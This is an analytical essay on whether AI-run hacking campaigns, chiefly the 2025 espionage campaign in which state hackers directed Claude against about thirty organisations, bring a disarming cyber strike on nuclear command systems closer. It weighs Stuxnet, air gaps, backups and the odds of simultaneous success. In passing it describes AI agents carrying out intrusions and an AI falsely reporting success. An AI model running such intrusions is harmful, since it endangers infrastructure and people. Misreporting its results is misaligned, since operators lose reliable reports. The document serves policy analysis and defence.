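The most likely candidate is a power plant in Britain. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, relays a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into the plant and prompted a four-day shutdown, with no effect on the country's wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached remain unknown. The connection to AI is indirect. American officials had warned that hackers were using an AI-written script against American industrial controllers, devices that run pumps and other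 machinery. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. Nobody has shown that the hackers used AI in the British attack, let alone that an AI agent ran it.

The American attacks struck water systems. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that hackers targeted more than 100 internet-connected systems in July without causing significant disruption. In some towns they altered the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water. On 17 August the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (2026) wrote that there was no evidence of AI in these attacks, many of which exploited default or weak passwords. Two days later, US agencies issued the warning about AI-written scripts. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026)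 says the scripts were for reconnaissance and developing the ability to attack. Using AI to write scripts that a person can run falls well short of AI carrying out an operation by itself.

Other cases are weaker still. In January 2026 hackers used Claude to identify the monitoring screens of a Mexican water utility but failed to reach its controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The same article mentions hackers who tampered with refrigeration in French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires, but it does not connect that attack to AI. One of the ShinyHunters crews claimed it could control the current in home electric-car chargers, but Anthropic does not report that it did so.

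A wave of failures in November 2026 looked more alarming. Within days, outages hit Microsoft's email, American flights, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency's highly classified internal communications network. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed the patching and upgrading of old systems and said the outages were not a cyberattack. Herbert Lin of Stanford, an editor of the 2009 National Research Council report, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures but would not rule it out. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI had played an indirect part by finding so many flaws that organisations had to patch huge numbers of systems at once.

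Public records are a poor guide to intrusions into military networks. A town has to tell its residents when their water may be unsafe, but a government that lost part of its command system to hackers would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the government behind the attack might too.

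## The argument from the campaign to a disarming strike, and who comes close to making it

No public account shows an AI agent disabling a weapon or a command system, so anyone who sees the 2025 campaign as a step towards a disarming strike has to get there by inference. Written out in full, the inference would be:

1. AI agents can do most of the work of an intrusion.
2. They can do it against many targets at once.
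3. Their ability is improving fast.
4. A state with a large lead in AI could therefore get into a rival's military networks wherever it needed to.
5. Once inside, it could disable those networks together, before the rival could retaliate.

Nobody appears to have published this whole argument with the 2025 campaign as its evidence, but several writers hold parts of it, and a reader could easily combine them. Governments might also act on the argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

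The campaign is direct evidence for the first two premises. The first problem is the "therefore" in the fourth, which depends on two unstated assumptions, that some state will get far enough ahead of its rivals in AI and that a military network is the same sort of target as a company's, only harder. The phrase "at once" also needs a stricter meaning in the fifth premise, which requires every success to hold at the same hour. In the campaign, Claude worked on about thirty targets during the same few weeks, and GTG-1002 lost nothing if one break-in succeeded a week after another.

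### Warnings that the campaign prompted

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, linked the campaign to nuclear weapons within days. In Breaking Defense's *Chinese use of Claude AI for hacking will drive demand for AI*, he said that nuclear states should urgently discuss the implications of "automated agentic cyber attacks against NC3", which he warned would end badly.

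Shanahan seems to have worried that such an attack could go wrong, and did not predict that it would work. He thought Claude's errors in the campaign showed that people would be crazy to let AI agents operate without human oversight. An agent that made similar errors inside a rival's warning system might start a war that neither government wanted. He also said AI agents would not necessarily make well-secured government networks easier to break into, which casts doubt on the fourth premise.

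The other experts whom Breaking Defense interviewed agreed that agents could not yet hack the hardest targets. Joshua Wallin of the Center for a New American Security could not imagine Claude being very useful for an intricate attack that also required physical access, like the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear sites. They spoke a year before GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the UK government's hardened Zero Energy network, so their doubts about the software are now dated, but an attack like Stuxnet would still require physical access.

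Jason Healey suggested that the campaign could matter more indirectly. If AI makes China's weakest hacking teams much more productive, China can save its best teams for the hardest targets. Claude wouldn't need to go near a command network for this to happen. If a state's elite hackers now spend half their time on ordinary companies, handing that work to AI would double the time they have for military systems. But twice as much time may achieve very little against a network with no outside connections.

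*Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, an essay published about a month after Anthropic's report, draws much broader conclusions from the campaign. It calls the hackers' capabilities "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects AI hacking to improve as satellites did after Sputnik 1, which could do little except send radio signals and had batteries that lasted three weeks. It argues that computing power could replace skilled labour as the main limit on the number of attacks, so a group that would once have targeted one embassy could target every embassy in Europe. A footnote concedes that Anthropic's report leaves unclear whether Claude kept its targets separate throughout the attacks or only during reconnaissance.

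The essay was right that the capabilities would improve. Its comparison with Sputnik works less well as an argument about nuclear weapons, which the essay doesn't discuss. The launch frightened Americans largely because a rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* explains that the launch indicated the Soviet Union could send a nuclear weapon anywhere in the world. An agent that can enter a company's network through the internet has no comparable way to reach an isolated command post.

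In *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026), Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, compares Claude Mythos Preview with nuclear weapons but does not argue from the 2025 campaign to a disarming strike, as the title might suggest. A state with nuclear weapons can coerce another without defeating it in battle, and Krishnan thinks that models like Mythos will give nearly anyone a similar power. Krishnan gives the campaign one sentence and relies instead on evidence that Mythos turned known flaws into working exploits 72.4 percent of the time and found thousands of zero-days, of which software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent.

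Krishnan expects defenders to struggle because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. In a disarming strike, however, the attacker has to block every channel that could carry a launch order, and the defender needs only one that still works. Krishnan's conclusion may therefore hold for hospitals and water utilities but not for nuclear forces. Krishnan's main fear is also that criminals and amateurs will soon have these abilities, whereas the fourth premise requires one state to keep them to itself.

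### How close Amodei comes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to making the argument than anyone else discussed here. In a January 2026 essay, he mentioned both AI-run espionage and the possible failure of nuclear deterrence, but he did not use one as evidence for the other.

Amodei mentioned the espionage in a passage on biological weapons. He noted that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, including on a large scale and for state-sponsored espionage, but he worried about them less than about biology because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

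Amodei discussed nuclear weapons later, when he considered how one country might use AI to dominate others. The AI he had in mind, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is much more powerful than Claude. He was not sure that a threatened country could deter the attacker with nuclear weapons, because such an AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He also wrote that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world. He argued that cyber defence might keep up with attack when both sides have equally good AI, but that a country with weaker AI would be unable to defend itself.

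This covers the first four premises and raises the fifth as a possibility. But the only nuclear target that Amodei suggested could be hacked was the warning satellites, and blinding them would not stop a submarine from firing later. He didn't estimate how likely any of these attacks were to succeed. He argued that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, and that nuclear-armed democracies should make their forces more secure. That advice is sensible even if a disarming strike is very unlikely, so people can accept it without believing that such a strike is feasible.

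Five months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War marines, and a country even three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen. The comparison leaves out deterrence, because medieval swordsmen could not destroy the marines' home cities after losing the battle. Amodei gave Mythos Preview as proof that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence", and that argument did not draw on the campaign his own company had uncovered.

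### Arguments about deterrence that don't need the campaign

Pimpale thinks that a state with a large AI lead could achieve a disarming strike, but mainly by building weapons and sensors more cheaply. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would spend only a tenth as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to make savings on this scale possible by the mid-2030s. A state could then afford enough satellites to find submarines and enough interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its first strike.

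Hacking has a supporting role. To launch on warning, a state has to detect the attack, pass the data to its leaders, decide what to do, send the order and launch the missiles before they are destroyed. An attacker who delays any of these steps for long enough can destroy the silos first. Pimpale writes that AI research would help an attacker most directly with causing such a delay, because this is almost entirely a problem of software and intelligence. It is also the hardest kind of attack to guarantee, and a rival who noticed someone probing the system might raise its level of alert. The shorter article describes hacking the warning systems outright as unlikely, and cites Mythos only as a sign that AI could help confuse or delay them.

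Pimpale's own timings suggest that an attacker may hardly need hacking to destroy the silos. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, and leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. If both estimates are right, the missiles would destroy the silos before the order went out, even with every computer working normally. A successful hack would give the attacker a larger margin for error. The attacker would still have to find the defender's submarines at sea, which is why Pimpale calls degrading launch on warning necessary but not sufficient.

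*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers an even larger technological lead and still argues that a disarming strike, though it might be possible, would not be certain enough to succeed to justify the risk. Backup commanders could still send a launch order through hardened satellites or an airborne command post, so an attack on NC3 would probably prevent a launch decision for only minutes or hours. The attacker would have to find and destroy the remaining weapons in that time. On whether the United States could undermine China's deterrent in this way, the essay concludes "probably not", because China has its own AI industry and could use any delay to protect its forces better. It rates Russia's prospects much lower, and expects the country to fall behind economically until its weapons no longer protect it.

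*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview described earlier, adds that an attacker would struggle to feel certain because nobody can test a first strike, or its malicious software, on the actual target. GTG-1002 did not face this problem, because Claude tried its exploits on the victims themselves and could try something else if one failed. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike in ways that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome.

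| Writer | AI can run many intrusions and is improving fast | A lead would open military networks | Entry could disarm a rival | Use of the 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | Accepts the first part | Doubtful if they are well secured | Fears attacks on NC3 but does not predict success | Prompted his warning |
| *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste* | Yes | Not discussed | Not discussed | Main evidence |
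| Krishnan | Yes | Expects the ability to spread | Not discussed | One sentence |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes, with much stronger AI | Possible | An example in a passage on biological weapons |
| Pimpale | Yes | Partly | Only together with missiles and interceptors | None in the June 2026 article |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Assumes far stronger AI | Possibly, with a very large lead | Too uncertain to attempt | None |

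### What one campaign adds to a trend

Some readers took the campaign mainly as a sign of how fast AI was improving. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* called it a warning that "the future is consistently arriving ahead of schedule", and cited an earlier Anthropic finding that capabilities were doubling every six months. A news report in the AI Incident Database said, more carefully, that AI's cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. One such doubling doesn't show that the next will also take six months.

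Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a longer record. Woodward and Rogoyski report its finding that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model of eighteen months before. If the growth was steady, the doubling time is:

18 months ÷ log₂ 6 ≈ 7 months

This matches the seven-month doubling time that METR found for AI tasks in general, which the Sputnik essay cites. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about £65.

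Tests like this can measure a trend because different models attempt the same task. The 2025 campaign is a single observation that wasn't measured on a standard scale. Claude acted more independently in September than in the earlier "vibe hacking" case, which humans directed throughout. But the hackers, victims and software were all different, so the change may owe more to GTG-1002's framework than to a better model.

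Suppose that tests put the doubling time at 7 months, give or take 1 month, and that the campaign by itself also suggests 7 months, but give or take 6. These margins are invented, though the second is probably generous. The standard way to combine two independent estimates gives more weight to the more precise one, and the new margin is:

1 ÷ √(1/1² + 1/6²) ≈ 0.986 months

Adding the campaign has narrowed the margin by about ten hours.

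The campaign is better evidence of how quickly attackers put new abilities to use. The Incalmo team published research on its approach in January 2025, and by September a group of spies was using a similar one against real organisations. Anthropic had predicted that these capabilities would keep evolving, but wrote that what stood out was "how quickly they have done so at scale", which no laboratory test could have shown. A military command would presumably want far more evidence than a spy agency before relying on such a tool, so those eight months are a poor guide to how soon a command might use it for a first strike.

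The third premise is therefore well supported, mostly by other evidence, but a trend on one kind of network may not continue on another. In the British tests, the models did much worse on work for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code), and on operations that required them to manage several processes at once. An attack on unfamiliar military equipment would probably involve a lot of both. But AISI's wrong prediction about Zero Energy shows that experts can also underestimate the models.

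### Whether the campaign shows that any country has a lead

If Anthropic's attribution is correct, Chinese state hackers carried out the campaign with a commercial model from an American company and tools that anyone can download. This is evidence that they had access to good AI, and if anything it suggests that China's own models were worse at the time. Criminals and political activists were using similar methods within a year. Just Security concluded that the United States should manage the spread of these capabilities and strengthen its technical lead over China, which assumes that the victim's side is already ahead.

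The Sputnik essay argues that China was ahead in a different sense, because its hackers had worked out how to attack with American models before Americans had. It points out that Anthropic's testers had judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 unable to run mostly autonomous operations. But it also cites the Incalmo research, in which Americans described the basic method months before the campaign. As far as is publicly known, GTG-1002 was the first to use the method on this scale against real victims. American intelligence agencies may have done the same, and they would be unlikely to announce it.

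Writers also disagree about how large a lead would have to be. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a difference of several months could give a massive strategic advantage. Amodei's comparison of marines with swordsmen is about a three-year lead. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the number of steps an agent can complete in a simulated attack doubles every seven months, a seven-month lead means about twice as many steps, and a three-year lead about 35 times as many (2^(36/7)). An agent that can complete twice as many steps as a rival's agent might get into many more companies, but it is hard to believe that this alone would get it into every command network in China.

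The size of the lead also depends on the task. In July 2026 the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete such an attack only three months earlier. But Kimi K3 was further behind in a test of developing exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, software that web browsers use to run code. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models, which their owners do not release for download, achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

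So China was close behind in linking the steps of an attack but much further behind in a difficult kind of exploit development. The latter is probably more useful against a well-guarded network, where the known ways in no longer work. This supports the idea of a national lead better than anything in the 2025 campaign does. However, it comes from a single benchmark, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

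A defender of the fourth premise can reply that the campaign could never have revealed a serious lead, because companies keep their strongest models from the public. Hackers who rent a public model show only what public models can do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, for example, it gave access only to just over fifty selected companies, for defensive work. A government can also try to reserve a lead for itself. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

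The reply is correct, but it makes the campaign irrelevant to the fourth premise. If a lead can exist only where campaigns like GTG-1002's cannot reveal it, then finding such a campaign is no reason to believe that a lead exists.

A hidden lead also has to last. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months, according to Krishnan, who thinks even that is optimistic. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Amodei and Pimpale think a lead could instead last, because the country with the best AI can use it to build the next generation faster. Pimpale estimates that turning a sufficient AI lead into the satellites, missiles and interceptors for a first strike would take two to five years, so an eighteen-month lead would run out before the weapons were ready.

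The best argument for taking the cyber route seriously is that hacking needs no factories, so a lead of a few months might be enough to use it. But much of the preparation is slow, especially if it involves tampering with a rival's supply chain. An attacker with a brief lead would need most of its access in place before the lead began.

The attacker would also have to know that it was ahead. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. If one country can keep its best model secret, so can its rival, and the rival may already have used its own model to find and fix the flaws the attack depends on.

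## From copying data to disabling weapons: what the campaign did not test

A state could have a large lead in AI, and be right to trust that lead, but still be far from able to carry out a disarming strike. GTG-1002 copied files from a handful of organisations. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to break into much better protected networks, disable nearly all of them within the same few minutes, and know beforehand that the attack would succeed.

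### Getting into the right networks

Experts told Breaking Defense that AI agents could not yet hack the hardest targets, but they expected agents to do much better against weak ones. Jason Healey could imagine Claude being great for attacking the smaller companies that supply the American military, but not the major contractors, and said much the same of federal agencies. Nuclear command and control systems often sit behind air gaps, so a commercial tool would struggle even to find them.

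Nobody has reported that GTG-1002 tried to enter such a system, so the campaign is no evidence about whether an agent could. A much older attack gives a better idea of what doing so takes.

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which used centrifuges, machines that spin very fast to separate out the useful kind of uranium. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes it as the first cyberattack known to have destroyed physical equipment. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* infers that the worm reached them on a removable drive, which an employee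 may have unknowingly carried in after using an infected personal computer.

The Stuxnet operation took a lot of money and time. CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, an essay from a Washington think tank, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds that Iran identified the breach only in 2010, about four years after an early version of the worm seems to have got in. Langner's *Stuxnet analysis*, based on three years of forensic work, found that the makers had aimed the worm at one specific target.

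The damage was still temporary. The worm may have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them, and Lewis (2020) cites an estimate that the worm delayed the nuclear programme by a year and a half to two years. Such a delay is valuable against a country still trying to build a bomb, but an attacker facing finished weapons can't wait for them to break down a few at a time.

| | 2025 campaign | Stuxnet | Disarming cyber strike |
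|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | The internet | Probably a removable drive | Many routes, some across air gaps |
| Software | Mostly open-source tools | Written for one plant | Probably written for each system |
| Targets | About thirty | One | Nearly every channel for launch orders |
| Time | Weeks | Years | Probably years |
| Aim | Useful files | Gradual, hidden damage | Silence at a chosen hour |
| Room for failure | Most targets | Some | Almost none |

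People have drawn opposite lessons from Stuxnet. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) complains that defenders who responded by stressing air gaps had failed to understand how the attack worked. Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) concludes that turning code into a weapon is complex enough to make attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. Both can be right, because an air gap does not keep out a rich and patient attacker but does force that attacker to spend years on a single plant.

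AI could make parts of such an operation much cheaper. The Institute thinks the attackers may have begun with the personal computers of Natanz staff, which are ordinary machines that AI agents handle well. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that an agent inside an isolated network could choose its actions from what it found there, without outside instructions. That would be a real advance on Stuxnet, if attackers could get a capable enough model into the network.

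Attackers can also use weakly defended networks to reach better defended ones. According to CISA, some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones. A contractor that maintains equipment for a command post may be far easier to break into than the command post, so an agent that can break into only Healey's smaller suppliers might still help an attacker reach a more important target.

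Not all of NC3 is behind an air gap. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that some American warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and probably connect to other military networks. Russian experts disagree about how vulnerable their own country's systems are. Acton quotes three who think Russia's nuclear command systems are so isolated that hackers probably can't reach them, and a fourth who fears that cyber weapons could paralyse the whole system. A foreign attacker would have trouble finding out who is right if even well-connected Russians can't agree.

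### From reading a database to stopping a machine

When Claude searched a technology company's databases, it used them much as their makers intended, because a database gives an intruder with the right password the same answers as an employee. Sabotage usually means making a machine do something its designers tried to prevent, which requires knowledge of the machine as well as the network. Even though Stuxnet's targets were centrifuges that Van Dine (2016) calls "fragile" and "antiquated", its makers had to know how a centrifuge breaks. They also had to send falsely reassuring readings to the plant's operators so that nobody would discover the cause.

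The closest public precedent for hacking missiles is very uncertain. The CSIS essay mentions a belief that American cyberattacks caused some of North Korea's missile tests to fail in 2017, but says there is no concrete evidence for it. New missiles often fail without sabotage. Even if the attacks worked, they stopped only some test launches, while a disarming strike would have to stop a whole arsenal.

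One reply is that attackers prepare by spying, and Volt Typhoon is the best example. Besides renewing its stolen passwords, the group studied the layout of its victims' networks and tried manufacturers' default passwords on industrial equipment. In some cases it could have disrupted the cooling of server rooms or the controls of energy and water systems. TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) describes a strategic shift in Chinese hacking from espionage towards preparing for disruption, and warns that destructive attacks could "impede military readiness" in a major crisis.

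The preparation has continued. According to SoylentNews, the industrial security company Dragos found in its 2026 annual report that a group closely linked to Volt Typhoon had got inside the systems that run industrial processes at American utilities. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, said that everything the group took was useful only for disruption or destruction. A different group copied network diagrams, alarm data and process information from engineers' computers, apparently to develop attacks later. In October 2026 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that hackers linked to Beijing wanted to be able to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

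Dragos also describes one group breaking in and handing its access to another for deeper intrusions, a division of labour like the one Anthropic suspected in the 2025 campaign.

This shows that the campaign could have been preparation for sabotage, but not that it was. American agencies recognised that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because it ignored what a spy would want, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value. Volt Typhoon is also weak evidence about AI, because CISA describes people typing commands by hand. No public account shows Volt Typhoon using its access to disable anything, so outsiders can't tell how much of that access would work in an attack.

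Copied data could also help to disarm a rival without any sabotage. If an army's own network records where its mobile missile launchers are, an intruder who reads those records can help the attacker aim missiles at them. Acton notes that no practical number of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously, while an intruder in the right network might. Of everything Claude did in the campaign, searching large stores of data for the few valuable items has the clearest use in nuclear war. But a state can easily defend against this by not recording the positions, or by recording false ones for intruders to find. For example, only the people aboard an American missile submarine know where it is while it is on patrol.

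Acton calls a permanent "kill switch" for NC3 fanciful, because a state with enough time could find ways to use its weapons without the broken electronics, and some states may already have prepared such workarounds. Disrupting NC3 would at best give an attacker a "pause button", which would probably delay some forces longer than others. A pause would still help an attacker whose missiles were already in the air, partly because a staggered retaliation is easier to intercept.

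In *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Travis Veillon expects AI hacking to make military networks unreliable rather than produce a decisive strike. The networks would stay online, but fuel would go to the wrong place and orders would arrive late. This could do a lot of harm to an army in a conventional war, but it would be of little use for disarming a nuclear power, which could still retaliate once a delayed launch order arrived.

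### Thirty targets at the same hour

Lohn accepts, for many goals, the common claim that hackers have an advantage because they need to succeed only once. But Lohn notes that attackers sometimes need their successes within a short time, and then a few failures can defeat them. A disarming strike is the extreme case of this problem.

Imagine that a rival's ability to order a launch depends on thirty systems, the same number as the organisations in the campaign, and that the attacker has to disable all of them. The number is only an illustration. If the attacker has the same chance *p* of disabling each system, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all thirty is:

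p³⁰

If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of success at each of thirty systems, its chance of succeeding at all of them is about 4 percent. With a 99 percent chance at each, it is about 74 percent, so the attacker would still miss at least one system about one time in four. To have a 95 percent chance of complete success, the attacker would need to succeed at each system 99.8 percent of the time. A 90 percent success rate would be very good for a spy, who would get into 27 of the thirty systems on average.

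Independence is a strong assumption, though, and real systems can violate it in ways that help the attacker. Lohn distinguishes between a weakness that many products share because their programmers used the same code and a single component that many other systems depend on. In either case, one flaw can bring down many targets. This can happen even by accident, as it did in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries.

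Volt Typhoon has looked for such shared points. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes how the group attacked software that administrators use to manage many machines or network links from one place, sometimes with zero-days. An intruder who controls this software can reach what it manages without working through the network machine by machine. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider identifies possible equivalents in nuclear forces, including sensors from a single supplier, common computer chips and reliance on one satellite navigation system.

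Backups make a disarming strike harder, as long as they differ from the systems they replace. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states invest heavily in command systems that run on different frequencies and use different software, if they use digital technology at all. If each of the thirty systems has a separate backup, the attacker has to disable sixty.

| Arrangement | Chance of total success at 90% each | At 99% each |
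|---|---|---|
| Thirty independent systems | 4% | 74% |
| Thirty systems, each with an independent backup | 0.2% | 55% |
| Thirty systems that share one flaw, so that all fail or none do | 90% | 99% |

The gap between the last two rows matters more than any plausible improvement in an agent's skill. It depends on how the defender built its systems, and the campaign provides no information about that. For example, a backup that runs the same software as the main system may add almost no protection.

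Shared software is also a risk for the attacker. If the whole plan relies on one flaw, a single update could close every route, and a defender who finds the intruder in one system will know what to look for in the others.

The attacker also has to keep access to every system until it is needed. Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance each month of finding the intruder in any one system. Over a year, the chance that they find none of the thirty intrusions is 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 3 percent. A spy facing the same odds would expect to lose access to three or four systems and keep the rest. Volt Typhoon's five years inside some networks show that long access is possible, but American investigators eventually found the group and warned everyone else.

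We can learn very little about any of this from the campaign, because GTG-1002 never needed two of its attacks to succeed at the same time. An AI agent might be good at coordinating a simultaneous attack, since it can run thirty copies of itself and needs no sleep. But starting thirty attacks together is easier than making them succeed together.

### Knowing that it worked

A spy can quickly tell whether a theft has succeeded by opening the stolen file or logging in with the stolen password. An attacker who plants software to block launch orders can't test it this way. The software has to lie dormant until the strike, so the attacker can know only that it seems to be in place. Whether it works would become clear only when the other side tried to launch its missiles, and by then the attacker would have started a nuclear war.

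In the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had not. If an agent wrongly reported that it could disable a launch system, the operators might have no safe way to check. A few such errors would be enough to ruin a strike. If each of thirty reports has a 2 percent chance of being false, and the errors are independent, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one is false. On the university network, two of ARTEMIS's 11 findings were invalid. At that rate, the chance that all thirty reports would be true is about 0.2 percent. Newer models may well do much better, but nobody has measured how often they are wrong about launch systems.

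The rival could also deceive the agent. Acton suggests that a state might use an intrusion to pass false information to the intruder. Stuxnet showed Iranian engineers normal readings while their machines were failing. A nuclear power could do the reverse and show an intruder a failing command network while the real one still worked.

Attackers normally deal with uncertainty by practising. Leaked files from a Chinese company called CyberPeace describe a platform, Expedition Cloud, for rehearsing attacks on copies of foreign networks. According to The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*, the platform copies power, energy transmission and transport networks belonging to China's opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina. One team maps the copied network, and another uses the map to attack it. The platform records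 every step so that analysts can replay an attack and compare methods. Experts who examined the files were highly confident that they were authentic.

Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told The Record that hackers could map a real network, leave, practise on a copy and then return to move quickly through the real one. AI agents could help at every stage. Claude's notes on its victims listed services and mapped internal networks, which is the kind of information needed to build such a copy. An agent could practise on the copy thousands of times.

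But a rehearsal on a copy of the network is reliable only if the copy is accurate. Winter-Levy argues that secrecy around NC3 keeps an attacker from learning the details needed to make such a copy. Testing the software on the real network could look like the start of a first strike. The attacker can't easily use a smaller operation as a trial either. Acton explains that sophisticated malicious software usually has to be tailored to one target, and that it stops working once the victim discovers it, cleans its networks and fixes the flaw it exploits.

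Lalwani asked listeners whether the president would believe, without question, a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president with any doubt would presumably hold back, given the consequences of a mistake. This is a good argument, but it assumes a cautious leader. Schneider cites war games which suggest that having a cyber weapon makes players overconfident, and that this is especially dangerous when the weapon threatens a rival's second strike. An overconfident leader might attempt a strike that isn't feasible.

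Even an attacker who was certain that the rival's command network had been disabled could not be sure that the missiles would not be launched. Lalwani pointed out that British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander decides that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leadership was destroyed. Cutting off communications might delay forces that need an order, but it might also help persuade a British submarine commander to open the letter.

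Winter-Levy thinks hacking might still buy time to find submarines and mobile launchers, though he stresses how uncertain any judgement about it must be. Buying time is close to Acton's pause button, but the strict version of a disarming cyber strike would require hacking alone to achieve much more.

### When the victim finds the intruder

An intrusion that could not disarm a nuclear power may still frighten it, and many writers on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons worry about this more than about a successful strike. The CSIS essay argues that leaders who believe hackers have breached their systems, and who fear they have lost the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, may be tempted to use their weapons while they still can.

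The danger is greatest if the victim cannot tell whether an intrusion is meant for spying or sabotage. Suppose that during a crisis China finds American software in the network that carries its launch orders. It may not have time to work out what the software does. Even if Chinese experts establish that the program only copies data, the same flaw could let in a more harmful one. They would also know that some of their defences had failed. Acton contrasts this with satellite spying, where the target usually can't tell whether its camouflage is working. China might respond by sending its mobile launchers out of their bases, and an American observer could take that for preparation to attack.

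*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) studied the risk of this kind of escalation between the United States and China. It examined how leaders on both sides think, how their hackers operate and how the two countries deal with each other in cyberspace. It concluded that the risk "cannot be dismissed".

Acton describes two other ways a state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. Software meant for a conventional military network could spread into a nuclear one, which is more likely where the two share equipment. The victim could also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks while it was preparing to bomb Iraq. American officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

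Even if no one has broken in, a state that thinks its opponent's hackers are too good to detect could reasonably suspect an attack without finding any sign of one, and could mistake an ageing component's failure for sabotage. Fear can also change how states look after their weapons in peacetime. They might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, in case hackers use the locks to disable the weapons, or give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. Both steps would help preserve a second strike but would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

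The historical record is more reassuring. Schneider reviews studies of real cyber operations, war games and surveys, and finds little sign that hacking makes crises more violent. If anything, people have been too cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by a cyber vulnerability. She still thinks cyberattacks are more likely to lead to accidental or inadvertent nuclear use than to a deliberate first strike, and she worries most about data tampering that makes operators distrust their own systems. Almost none of the real cases involved a nuclear power that had found a rival inside its launch network, so the record is a limited guide to how leaders would behave if that happened.

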